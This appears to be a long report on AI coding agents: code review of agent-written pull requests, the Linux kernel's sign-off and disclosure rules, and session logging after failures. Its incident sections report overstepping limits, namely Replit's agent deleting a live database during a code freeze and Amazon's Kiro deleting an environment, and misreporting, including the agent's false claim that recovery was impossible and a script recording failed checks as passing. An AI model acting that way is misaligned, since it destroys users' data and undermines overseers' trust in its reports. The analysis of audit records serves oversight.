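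A pull request with no recorded review may still have been checked, because a maintainer can read a patch and merge it without using GitHub's review feature. The amount of review also varies with the people involved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI had a review by a person other than the author, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it.

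The agent-written code that projects accept doesn't seem unusually faulty. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) studied 9,428 agent-written pull requests in 489 Python projects up to November 2025. Maintainers merged 77% of them, though the rate varied from 38% for the agent Devin to 90% for OpenAI's Codex. The researchers then compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with the same number written by people, and found that the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce a bug, or slightly less likely.

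This comparison can't show that review is unnecessary, because it leaves out the changes that maintainers rejected. The agents also did mostly repetitive, clearly defined work, and people might have made fewer mistakes on that kind of work too.

### Automation bias and what the experiments measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly, even when there is evidence that it is wrong. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent links a small interface change to the wrong issue and the change's author approves the link without checking it. Other agents then summarise the change incorrectly and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise.

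To test this directly, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same faulty code, tell only one group that an AI reviewer had approved it, and count the faults each group found. Several recent experiments measured related outcomes.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled sections for longer, by up to 60% in more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which indicates how closely someone reads, barely changed. The files contained deliberate faults, but the researchers didn't score how many the participants found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

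Fourteen of the 32 also used the prompt shown with the labelled code, either to check the code against it or to understand the context. Showing the prompt is an easy way to give a reviewer some of the intent behind a change.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) describes another experiment, in which each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. The researchers varied whether the code's author appeared to be junior or senior and whether the author was said to have used AI. The author's supposed rank affected the ratings, but the AI label didn't. Human reviewers have biases too, and an AI label may not be enough to make them more careful.

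In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that the level of explanation in an AI review changed how much developers trusted it and how often they agreed with it. The paper suggests that longer explanations may lead developers to question the AI more.

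The most informative result comes from a controlled study of expert developers, summarised in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). Experts who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident. The reviews drew their attention to the places the AI mentioned. Focusing on those places differs from blindly accepting the AI's review, but it could do similar harm if the serious fault is somewhere else.

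These experiments don't establish what share of faults people catch in AI-written code, or how that share changes when they have many reviews to do. Monperrus's claim that human scrutiny of such code is illusory therefore remains plausible but unproven.

### How many known bugs an AI reviewer finds

Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had found and fixed in real projects. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects and 800 from one company's private code. The AI reviewer examines the original change without being told that it contains a bug. It succeeds if one of its five most serious findings describes that bug.

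The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the open-source bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had found 47.7%.

Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that people discovered only after the merge. Human review, if there was any, had missed all of these, so this result strongly supports adding an AI reviewer. Opus 5 also caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the merge, but a team that replaced its reviewers with this agent would have missed the other fifth.

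On the company's private code, the agents' performance fell by as much as 25.5%. More of the bugs in that code required knowledge of the wider project, and the models couldn't have seen the code in training. Agents also did worse on large changes. They sometimes accepted a misleading description of the pull request. They seldom ran the code, and Opus 5 ran it in only 9.7% of its steps.

These figures are much better than BOBA-Bench's, where 53% of verdicts were correct, but the tests measure different things. CRBugBench gives an agent five chances to name a known bug and doesn't penalise false alarms, while a reviewer that blocks merges must also avoid blocking good code. The 71.9% also can't be applied to Cloudflare's system, which averages only 1.2 findings per review and may filter out some correct ones.

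### When two reviewers miss the same fault

Monperrus's main remedy for missed bugs is to run several agents and require them to agree. This works best if the agents miss different things.

Suppose a team receives 100 faulty changes and has two AI reviewers, each of which misses 30% of faults. The number that get past both is:

faults missed by both = 100 × (share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses)

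Suppose code contains 100 faults and two reviewers each miss 30% of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer also misses 30% of what the first missed, so 100 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 faults get through. If the reviewers have similar blind spots, the second might miss 80% of those 30 faults, and 100 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 get through. The second reviewer then catches only six additional faults instead of 21, even though each reviewer is as accurate as before.

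Two agents built on the same model learned from the same data, so they are likely to misread a request in the same way. Giving them different instructions changes what they look for, but they still have the same knowledge. Cloudflare's coordinator doesn't solve this problem, because its job is to judge the specialists' findings, which can remove false alarms, and not to search for bugs they all missed.

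Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, more strongly when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options, chance alone would produce about 33%.

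*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the overlap in reviews directly. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. When the same model reviewed them in two separate sessions, 52.2% of the errors that at least one session found were found by both. The overlap between different models was 37% to 46%.

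Two reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A cheaper model from another company gave no advantage over the original one.

Song's study also has incomplete records. The sessions with the original model left no raw output, only files that an agent wrote afterwards. Song discarded one set of reviews because 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so nobody could confirm that they came from a real review.

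Some faults are invisible to every model because none has the necessary information. In small tests for *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook programming errors in every run, but results were much less consistent for bugs that only someone familiar with the business rules would recognise. For example, one function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values, and in all five runs the reviewer raised a different concern and declared the function correct. When four models from three families reviewed five such bugs without a specification, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the bug.

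A human reviewer can bring that missing knowledge, but the study of expert developers suggests that reading the AI's comments first may make the reviewer less independent. A team could ask reviewers to read the diff and note their concerns before they open the AI review, and could choose reviewers for what they know. For the refund patch, a five-minute review by someone from the checkout team is more likely to cover guests than a review by a third language model with the same ticket.

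## The Linux kernel's rule that a human signs

Someone may later have to answer for a code change, no matter who reviews it. The Linux kernel project names that person in a line at the end of every patch. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs on most servers and, as part of Android, on most phones. Developers email their patches to public mailing lists. Maintainers, who each look after part of the code, review the patches and pass the good ones up to Linus Torvalds, who started the project and merges the final result.

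### What a signature certifies

The line consists of "Signed-off-by:" and the contributor's name and email address. By adding it, the contributor agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), which the project adopted in 2004 after a company called SCO claimed that Linux contained its code. The contributor certifies one of three things:

- They wrote the code, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under its open-source licence.
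- The code builds on earlier work whose licence, as far as they know, lets them submit it.
- Someone who certified one of these things gave them the code, and they haven't changed it.

Signers also accept that the contribution and their name will stay on public record indefinitely. Each maintainer who passes the patch on adds another Signed-off-by line, so an auditor can see who handled it.

The certificate covers where the code came from and the right to submit it, but not whether the code works or whether the signer has read it. A person could therefore honestly certify a patch that crashes the kernel. The sign-off line is plain text, not a cryptographic signature. Git, the program that stores the kernel's history, adds the line if the developer includes an option in the command that saves a change. An agent working on the developer's machine could use the same option and sign in the developer's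 name.

### The first version of the policy

According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), kernel developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written position at the project's 2025 Maintainers Summit, an invitation-only meeting of about 30 people. The developers there agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions weren't welcome and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin offered to write this down but didn't promise to enforce it.

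The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, which shipped with Linux 7.0 in 2026, forbids agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, on the ground that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, sign it and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The rule makes clear who must sign, which was a problem for Repairnator's makers when a project asked their bot for a contributor agreement.

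The duty to review goes further than the DCO, but it's less clear what full responsibility involves. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) takes it to include any legal problems the code causes. But the kernel's licence disclaims any warranty as far as the law allows, so in practice a submitter mostly has to answer maintainers' questions, repair the damage and accept a worse reputation.

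Signing for a model's code is also harder than signing for one's own. A model might reproduce code from its training data, and the submitter has no reliable way to find out whose code it was or what licence applied.

The policy also required contributors to disclose AI assistance by adding a line such as "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse", which gives the agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. Torvalds had doubted that documentation would help against low-quality AI patches, because the people who send them don't label them.

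### The dispute of July 2026

On 1 July, Christian Brauner's patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) proposed replacing the agent and model names with "LLM". The label would still warn reviewers who wanted to take extra care with AI-written code. According to the patch, naming the model gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information.

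The model's name could be useful later, though. If maintainers discovered that one version often wrote code that released memory too early, they could search the commit history for its patches and check them. Theodore Ts'o, another maintainer, gave a practical reason against requiring names: some developers use unreleased products whose names aren't public.

The next day, Jeff Layton's *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026) proposed abolishing the tag. Layton argued that many contributors didn't use it, that it advertised AI companies and that nobody had explained why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases, objected because he wanted to know when someone had used a language model so that he could review the patch accordingly. He said contributors could make up a name for the model if they liked, and that anyone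 who lied when he asked about AI use would be responsible for the lie.

A reviewer can act on such a warning only if honest contributors give it and those who hide their AI use are caught. Responding to Brauner's proposal, Vlastimil Babka, who works on the kernel's memory management, said nobody could enforce the rule, since a contributor can deny using AI and a maintainer has no definite proof. The eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues also left open whether a warning improves a review.

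Several developers thought the way a contributor had used the model mattered more. One proposed scale ran from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Konstantin Ryabitsev had already set up an agent to add a note such as "LLM [design, codegen, tests]" to its commits.

A reviewer would learn much more from that note than from "LLM". If a person designed the change and a model wrote only the tests, the reviewer can ask the person why the design is right, and should check whether the tests would catch a mistake in it. If the model did all three, the tests may share the design's mistakes. But the agent writes the note, so it can be wrong like any other work report.

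On 22 July, Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the documentation, asked in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* whether there was really a consensus for Brauner's version. He also reported that at least one maintainer was stripping Assisted-by tags from patches before applying them. An auditor reading the kernel's history therefore couldn't conclude from a missing tag that the contributor had used no AI, or even that they had failed to disclose it.

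### What the policy requires now

Brauner's version went into the document but didn't last long. By October, developers had recorded 18,533 non-merge changesets in the Linux 7.3 cycle, and only 1,884 of them, about 10%, carried the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) takes these figures from LWN, a news site that covers kernel development. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models.

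At the Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October, Corbet said the project should either enforce the Assisted-by requirement or drop it. Torvalds suspected that many people were ashamed to admit using AI and worried that a mandatory tag would scare others away from the tools. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a "Not-assisted-by" tag, which Arnd Bergmann said would help in deciding whom to spend time on. The participants agreed to drop Assisted-by, and Levin posted a patch the next day to remove it from the documentation.

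Copies of the document from different months therefore give different rules:

| Copy | Disclosure | Procedure for bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.0 | Assisted-by, with the agent's name and model version | None |
| September 2026 | "Assisted-by: LLM", with any analysis tools | Nine steps, including a request for the tag |
| November 2026 | No section on attribution and no tag | The same nine steps, without the tag |

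The duties to review, sign and take responsibility are the same in all three. The November copy of the Linux kernel documentation also still refers readers to separate guidelines on generated content. In July, Laurent Pinchart pointed out that those guidelines call for contributors to disclose code-generation tools, and Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that the guidelines will remain. So the project has abolished the tag but still asks contributors to disclose these tools.

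Maintainers at the summit still wanted to know how a contributor had made a patch, and suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. A contributor could say there, for example, that a model wrote the error handling and that they rewrote the locking by hand. But Git doesn't store the cover letter with the code, so someone investigating a fault years later would have to find the email in the mailing list's archive.

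LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when serious defects turn up, nobody will be able to tell easily whether a language model wrote the code. The loss is real but smaller than it sounds, because the tags were already so incomplete. If half of the 18,533 changesets had AI help, then so did about 7,400 of the 16,649 untagged ones, or 44%, and comparing faults in tagged and untagged code would reveal little about AI.

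Pinchart wanted some other form of disclosure to replace the tag. On 13 October Torvalds replied sarcastically that Pinchart should also give up compilers and write patches in assembler, a language close to the processor's own instructions. He meant that contributors must understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. The comparison is unfair to Pinchart, because a language standard defines what a compiled program should do, while nothing similar defines the right patch for a vague request. But this difference isn't a problem if the contributor understands the patch.

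### Bug reports that maintainers can check

The nine-step procedure is more useful to maintainers than a tag. Suppose an agent suspects that a driver reads past the end of a block of memory. It must first read the project's rules in full and note which version of the code it is examining. For any bug that isn't trivial, it then tries to write a reproducer, a small program or set of steps that triggers the fault. If the suspicion is wrong, the agent must stop.

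Otherwise the agent must write a fix, build the kernel and run the reproducer again. If the fault is still there, the agent discards that fix and tries another. The fix can't add build warnings and has to pass the project's automatic patch checker. The agent then saves the fix with a detailed explanation and a reference to the commit that introduced the bug.

The agent must also say explicitly if it couldn't build the fix, test it or reproduce the bug because, according to the document, maintainers "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". The agent then gives the result to its user, who reviews it and decides whether to send it. The agent must never send anything itself.

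Maintainers who saw an Assisted-by line knew to be careful but not what to look for. A maintainer can run a reproducer on the old code and watch it fail, then on the patched code and watch it pass, without trusting the agent or the submitter. If a contributor leaves out the reproducer, the maintainer can see that it's missing and ignore the report, whereas a missing tag could mean there was nothing to disclose.

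False bug reports take time to disprove. *Citation Needed* (Tabba, 2026), a conference proposal by a Google engineer, describes Sashiko, a bot that reviews patches on many kernel mailing lists. Sashiko finds real bugs, but in difficult parts of the kernel it also confidently reports bugs based on processor features that don't exist. Tabba thinks such a report is worse than a missed bug, since each one looks plausible enough to need investigating. Requiring a working reproducer would rule out many of them.

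The procedure has gaps. It lets an agent check a fix by repeating its analysis instead of running a reproducer, and the repeated analysis may contain the same mistake. It also recommends writing the fix in the session that found the bug, because the model still has its reasoning available, but any misunderstanding in that reasoning carries over too. The agent also writes the reproducer, so running it isn't fully an outside check, although the maintainer can read it and run it on a machine the agent can't access.

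A reproducer also shows only that a fault is gone. The refund patch would pass, because a refund with an empty payer field crashes the old code but not the new code. The nine steps would require the agent to report tests it couldn't run, but not choices it made, such as turning guests away. A tenth step could have the agent state the assumptions behind the fix.

Some signs suggest that AI contributions to the kernel are becoming less of a burden. BPF is the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026), its maintainer said in November that BPF was getting more AI-written fixes than AI bug reports. Torvalds thought most other areas hadn't reached that point. The rule that whoever reports a bug must also try to fix it may have helped, but models have also improved, and BPF is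 only one part of the kernel.

### Projects with other rules

Gentoo, which distributes a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. It's FOSS reports that Gentoo's council cited copyright risk, code quality and ethical concerns. The copyright risk is a good argument against the kernel's policy, because a contributor who uses no generated code doesn't have to certify the origin of code that nobody can trace. But a ban is as hard to enforce as a disclosure rule, and Gentoo also turns away fixes that would have worked. NetBSD, another operating system, is slightly less strict. It classes generated code as "tainted" and requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds it.

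Debian, another Linux distribution, considered a disclosure rule instead. According to LWN, its draft resolution called for a label such as "[AI-Generated]" and made contributors accountable for what they submit. They would have had to understand it fully and vouch for its technical merit, security, licence compliance and usefulness. The draft would have let contributors choose their tools, but prohibited them from giving AI tools private information, such as security reports that the project hadn't yet made public.

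Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, requires contributors to disclose AI use but forbids Assisted-by lines in commits, according to an LWN passage quoted in the July discussion. This keeps the disclosure out of the permanent record. The kernel's new arrangement is similar.

Mesa, which makes graphics software, also requires submitters to understand generated code, and the systemd project expects contributors to take full responsibility for their contributions and be able to reason about them. Maintainers can test that understanding by asking questions on the mailing list. The test is weaker than it used to be because a contributor can paste the question into an agent and send back its answer.

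### When the signer hasn't read the code

Suppose an agent writes a 6,000-line driver and a careful reader gets through 300 lines an hour. The submitter would need 20 hours to review it properly, but the Signed-off-by line doesn't show whether they did. If the driver later corrupts people's files, the submitter takes the blame however long they spent on the review.

Elish's "moral crumple zone" is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on the control panel had led them to think a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

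According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code, says yes to Copilot*, "humans take the fall for mistakes" under the kernel's policy. In Bovens's terms, the rule provides an identified person and a forum that can question them, since the maintainers and the mailing list are public. But the signer can't provide the explanation if they never understood the code.

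Defenders of the rule can reply that submitters, unlike plant operators, choose how much they take on. The operators at Three Mile Island had to deal with whatever the reactor did, but nobody has to send the kernel a 6,000-line driver. A submitter who has time to read only 500 lines can send 500. Full responsibility gives submitters a reason to do that, and it puts the work of reading on the person who chose to generate the code instead of on the maintainers.

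I find this convincing for a contributor who controls their own workload. It works less well when an employer wants twice as many patches, as the company that He and colleagues studied did, because the employee who signs the patches doesn't set the target. The rule also doesn't deter someone who wants a single patch in the kernel and doesn't care what the maintainers think of them afterwards.

Contributors don't seem to be showing much restraint so far. The 7.3 cycle came months after the policy took effect and had a record 18,533 changesets. This is weak evidence either way, because there might have been even more without the policy, and many of them may be fixes for real bugs.

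Maintainers can still protect themselves by refusing patches that are too large to inspect. The kernel's submission rules ask contributors to split their work into small, separate changes. A maintainer could also ask submitters to state in the cover letter which parts they read line by line and which tests they ran themselves. Some would lie, but a person who had only skimmed a driver would have to make a specific false claim instead of adding the same line everyone else adds.

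## Failures at Replit and Amazon, and the records agents leave

A person who signs for an agent's code, as the Linux kernel project requires, may have to explain a failure months later, and will need to know what the agent did. Outsiders learned surprisingly little about what agents did in two well-publicised failures. One was on Replit, a service where people build and run software by describing what they want to an agent, and the other was at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business.

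### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days using Replit's agent to build an app around a database of business contacts. He told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing. The agent then deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent had direct access to the live database while it was developing the app. SaaStr says it never thought the test and live versions would share a database, and that it had warned the agent 11 times in capital letters. Those warnings were only text in a conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

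When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run commands without permission and panicked when its database queries came back empty, according to Fortune (2025). It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had destroyed months of work. Tom's Hardware reports that when prompted to rate the damage, it gave a score of 95 out of 100. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version of the database.

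That last claim was false. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, credits Replit with the recovery. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. So the agent may have been wrong about the recovery without trying to deceive anyone.

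The press widely repeated the agent's confession, but it is poor evidence of the cause. A model asked why it did something will produce a plausible reason, and no log can confirm that it panicked. The confession's reference to "months of work" is also hard to reconcile with a nine-day project.

Better evidence never became public. The Stack points out that Lemkin didn't post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also doubts that an app he had built so quickly to test the product should be called "production". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a review "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV.

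Secondhand records of the incident also contain errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary that refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered the data. A researcher who counted incidents from such entries would record the loss as permanent.

Masad accepted responsibility on Replit's behalf. He called the deletion "unacceptable", said it should never have been possible and offered Lemkin a refund. The Stack put more of the blame on Lemkin, because Replit's quick-start guide explained how to restore an earlier version. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claims.

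Replit began giving each app separate development and live databases, and by default the agent can reach only the development one. It also improved the restore function, gave the agent access to its documentation and started work on a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. SaaStr welcomed most of this but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is the most useful change, because it still works when an agent ignores an instruction.

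### Amazon, December 2025

Citing four people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AWS system had been down for 13 hours in mid-December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran.

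Amazon published a rebuttal, calling the interruption brief and "extremely limited". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the problem and blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that determines what a person or program may do).

Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper's sources said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

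These accounts are mostly compatible. A role with overly broad permissions could have allowed the deletion, and Kiro could have chosen it. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the choice, but argues that the same thing could happen with any tool or with a manual change. The permissions would have allowed the deletion in those cases too, but an engineer with the same role might have repaired the environment instead.

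The main missing fact is whether anyone approved the deletion. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but users can configure which actions it may take. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't say how the engineer had configured Kiro, whether Kiro asked for authorisation, or what it told the engineer before and after. If Kiro described the deletion and the engineer approved it, "user error" is a reasonable description. If the engineer had let Kiro act without asking, the engineer's error was giving it that freedom, but Kiro still chose to delete.

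AWS investigated the cause internally but never published its report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders therefore have to decide whether to believe unnamed employees or AWS, which sells the tool.

Several employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident, involving another Amazon assistant, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the two sides disagree partly about which division the incident belonged to.

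Amazon blamed the user and Replit blamed its own product, but both companies responded by restricting access to live systems. AWS now requires a second engineer to review production access and has introduced staff training. These measures seem consistent with Amazon's explanation, because a second reviewer can catch both excessive permissions and bad decisions by an agent. The Decoder, however, thinks they fit poorly with that explanation.

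### What a session record must contain

The unanswered questions in these two cases suggest what an agent's session record should include. The table lists seven items and the question each could have answered. The last two columns cover a dashboard from GitLab, a company that hosts source code, and Agent Trace, an open format that the makers of the Cursor code editor proposed in January 2026.

| Item | A question it could have answered | GitLab's dashboard | Agent Trace, first draft |
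|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What did Lemkin's messages tell the agent before the deletion? | The developer's prompt | A link to the conversation |
| Acting identity | Did Kiro act under its own name or the engineer's? | The agent and the developer behind it | Whether a human, an AI or both wrote the lines |
| Authority | What could Kiro delete with the role it had? | Not mentioned | No |
| Tool calls | Which command deleted the contacts, and what had the queries returned? | The tools the agent called | Only if the linked conversation includes them |
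| Model version | Which of the two Claude models in use issued the command? | The model that ran | A model identifier |
| Approvals | Did an engineer agree to delete the environment? | Not mentioned | No |
| Resulting state | What was missing afterwards, and could anyone restore it? | The project the agent changed | The lines of code and their version |

The record of an agent's instructions should include what the model received, which can differ from what the user typed. SaaStr describes more than 100 hours of work with the agent. In a session that long, software often shortens earlier messages to fit the model's limits. If the shortened version left out the freeze, the agent no longer had that instruction when it acted. If the freeze was still there, the agent disregarded it. These faults need different fixes, and an investigator couldn't tell from Lemkin's messages alone which one had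 occurred.

An auditor needs the outputs of an agent's tool calls as well as the commands. The Replit agent claimed that its queries had returned no results before it deleted anything. If the logged outputs were empty, the records might already have been missing, or the agent might have searched in the wrong place. If the outputs showed full results, the agent's explanation would be false. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector makes the same kind of check on work reports.

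An account's authority covers everything it can do, while an approval covers one action that a person agreed to. At Amazon, the engineer's role evidently gave Kiro enough authority to delete the environment, but we can't infer from this whether the engineer wanted it deleted. The record should show whether a person or an agent gave each approval, which Manji could no longer establish for some of the merges at Bashi AI.

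Replit already saves much of a project's state. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each checkpoint captures the code, project files, connected databases and the conversation with the agent. Comparing the checkpoints before and after a deletion would show which records had disappeared, but might not show which command removed them if the agent had run several in between.

The state before the agent starts can matter as much. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a website's live systems, including years of course data, while using Claude Code. Because of a small setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not correctly distinguish real systems from those that were safe to delete. In a log of the commands alone, the deletion might look like a reasonable clean-up. To reveal the mistake, the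 record must also include the information about those systems that the agent received from the laptop.

Grigorev restored the data with help from AWS. He then wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed safety checks by letting it make the changes from start to finish. He has told outsiders more about the cause than Amazon has about Cost Explorer.

### What GitLab and Agent Trace capture

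GitLab offers its AI Governance Dashboard, in beta in October 2026, as a way to find out who ran an agent, what it did and who is accountable. For a session with one of GitLab's own agents, a user can see the prompt, the model, the tools the agent called and the project it changed. The record also lists any MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to outside data and tools.

The dashboard also includes other companies' agents, such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, which run on developers' own computers. Their sessions reach GitLab only if someone has installed the software that sends them. GitLab's announcement describes the full session view only for its own agents, so a team that relies on Claude Code should check how much of each session the dashboard would show.

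GitLab's dashboard covers four of the seven items fairly well: the instruction, the identity, the tool calls and the model. An auditor could look for approvals in the merge request, although these apply to the finished change, not to each command the agent ran. The most serious omission is the agent's authority. A log can show that an agent called a database tool without showing that the tool could delete live data, and a team would want to know about that risk before anything went wrong.

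Agent Trace organizes its records by code instead of by session. Its first draft records which lines of a file came from a person, an AI model or a mixture of the two, and can link those lines to the conversation that produced them. A reviewer wondering why the refund service rejects empty payers could find the line that rejects them and open the session in which the agent wrote it. This works only while someone keeps the conversation and lets the reviewer see it.

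The format would have done little to help at Replit or Amazon, because in both cases the damage came from an action on a live system. Deleting a database doesn't necessarily change any code. A team therefore needs a log of actions as well as a way to trace lines of code.

### Detecting changes to the record

An incident record is less useful if the people it might embarrass can edit it. In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages on its shopping website and app. Nolan reports that an internal document for the meeting originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that CNBC found someone had deleted the reference beforehand. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused that one.

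The deletion may have been an honest correction of a draft. Outsiders can't tell, because they don't have the document's history or the logs behind it.

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect such changes, even though it can't prevent them. One common method uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from a piece of text. Changing a single character of the text produces a different hash. The log stores a hash with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous entry's hash:

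hash of entry 41 = H(text of entry 41 + hash of entry 40)

Suppose a log has 200 entries and someone rewrites entry 41 to hide a deletion. The hash stored for that entry no longer matches its text. If they replace that hash, the hash for entry 42 no longer matches, and so on to the end. They would have to recalculate 160 hashes, which a computer can do almost instantly. The method therefore works only if someone else holds a copy of the final hash. An AI company could send the latest hash to the customer every hour, and the customer could later check the log against it.

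Hashes can't show that an entry was true when the log received it, or reveal an action that the software never logged. At Bashi AI, a merge script recorded failed checks as passing, and a chain of hashes would have preserved that false result.

Records are also vulnerable before they reach the protected log. GitLab lets users download an "immutable" copy of a session, but a background job on the developer's computer uploads Cursor and Codex sessions only every 30 minutes. Until then, the record is on a machine where the agent may be able to edit files. It would be safer for the database or cloud service to log each command itself, in a place the agent can't reach.

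### The privacy cost of stored prompts

A complete session record can contain a lot of private information. Developers paste error messages into prompts, and these may include passwords or customers' names. The agent's tool outputs can be worse, since a full log of Lemkin's session would contain any executives' details the agent had read from the database. Deleting those details from the database wouldn't remove them from the log.

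The record also exposes the developers, whose prompts show what they didn't understand, how often they needed help and how long each task took. A manager could rank employees using a record meant for investigating agents. If developers expect this, they may use an unapproved tool that keeps no record the company can see, which is the problem GitLab's dashboard is meant to solve.

GitLab gives access only to a group's owners and people they assign a special role. A team can reduce the risk further by storing prompts and outputs separately from the rest of the record. It might keep the times, commands, identities and approvals for several years, but delete the prompts after 90 days unless an incident is under investigation.

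A team can delete text without breaking the hash chain if the main log holds only a hash of each prompt. Adding a random value to the prompt before hashing it prevents anyone from guessing a short password and checking the guess against the log. If the team deletes the random value along with the prompt, the entry still shows that a prompt existed, but nobody can recover its text.

The drawback is that teams may be unable to answer some questions about old changes. If a guest complains about a refund six months after the merge, the team could still see which commands the agent ran and who approved the patch, but might not be able to read the request that led to it. Teams should therefore copy any disclosed assumptions into the pull request, which they normally keep and which rarely needs to contain private data.

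### Whether agents add logs to the software they write

A session record ends with the session, so the team depends on the software's own logs to find out what the code does afterwards. These logs contain messages that the software is programmed to write as it runs. If the refund patch rejects guests without logging anything, the team loses its best chance of noticing the rejections.

Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in 81 open-source repositories. They searched each change for added, altered or removed logging statements. Agents changed logging in about 21% of their pull requests, and people in about 23%.

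Comparing agents with people within each repository is more informative, because some projects need far more logging than others. Four repositories had no logging changes by anyone, which leaves 77. Agents changed logging less often than people in 45 of these (58.4%) and more often in 29. In a typical repository, agents changed logging about 16% less often than people, a modest difference.

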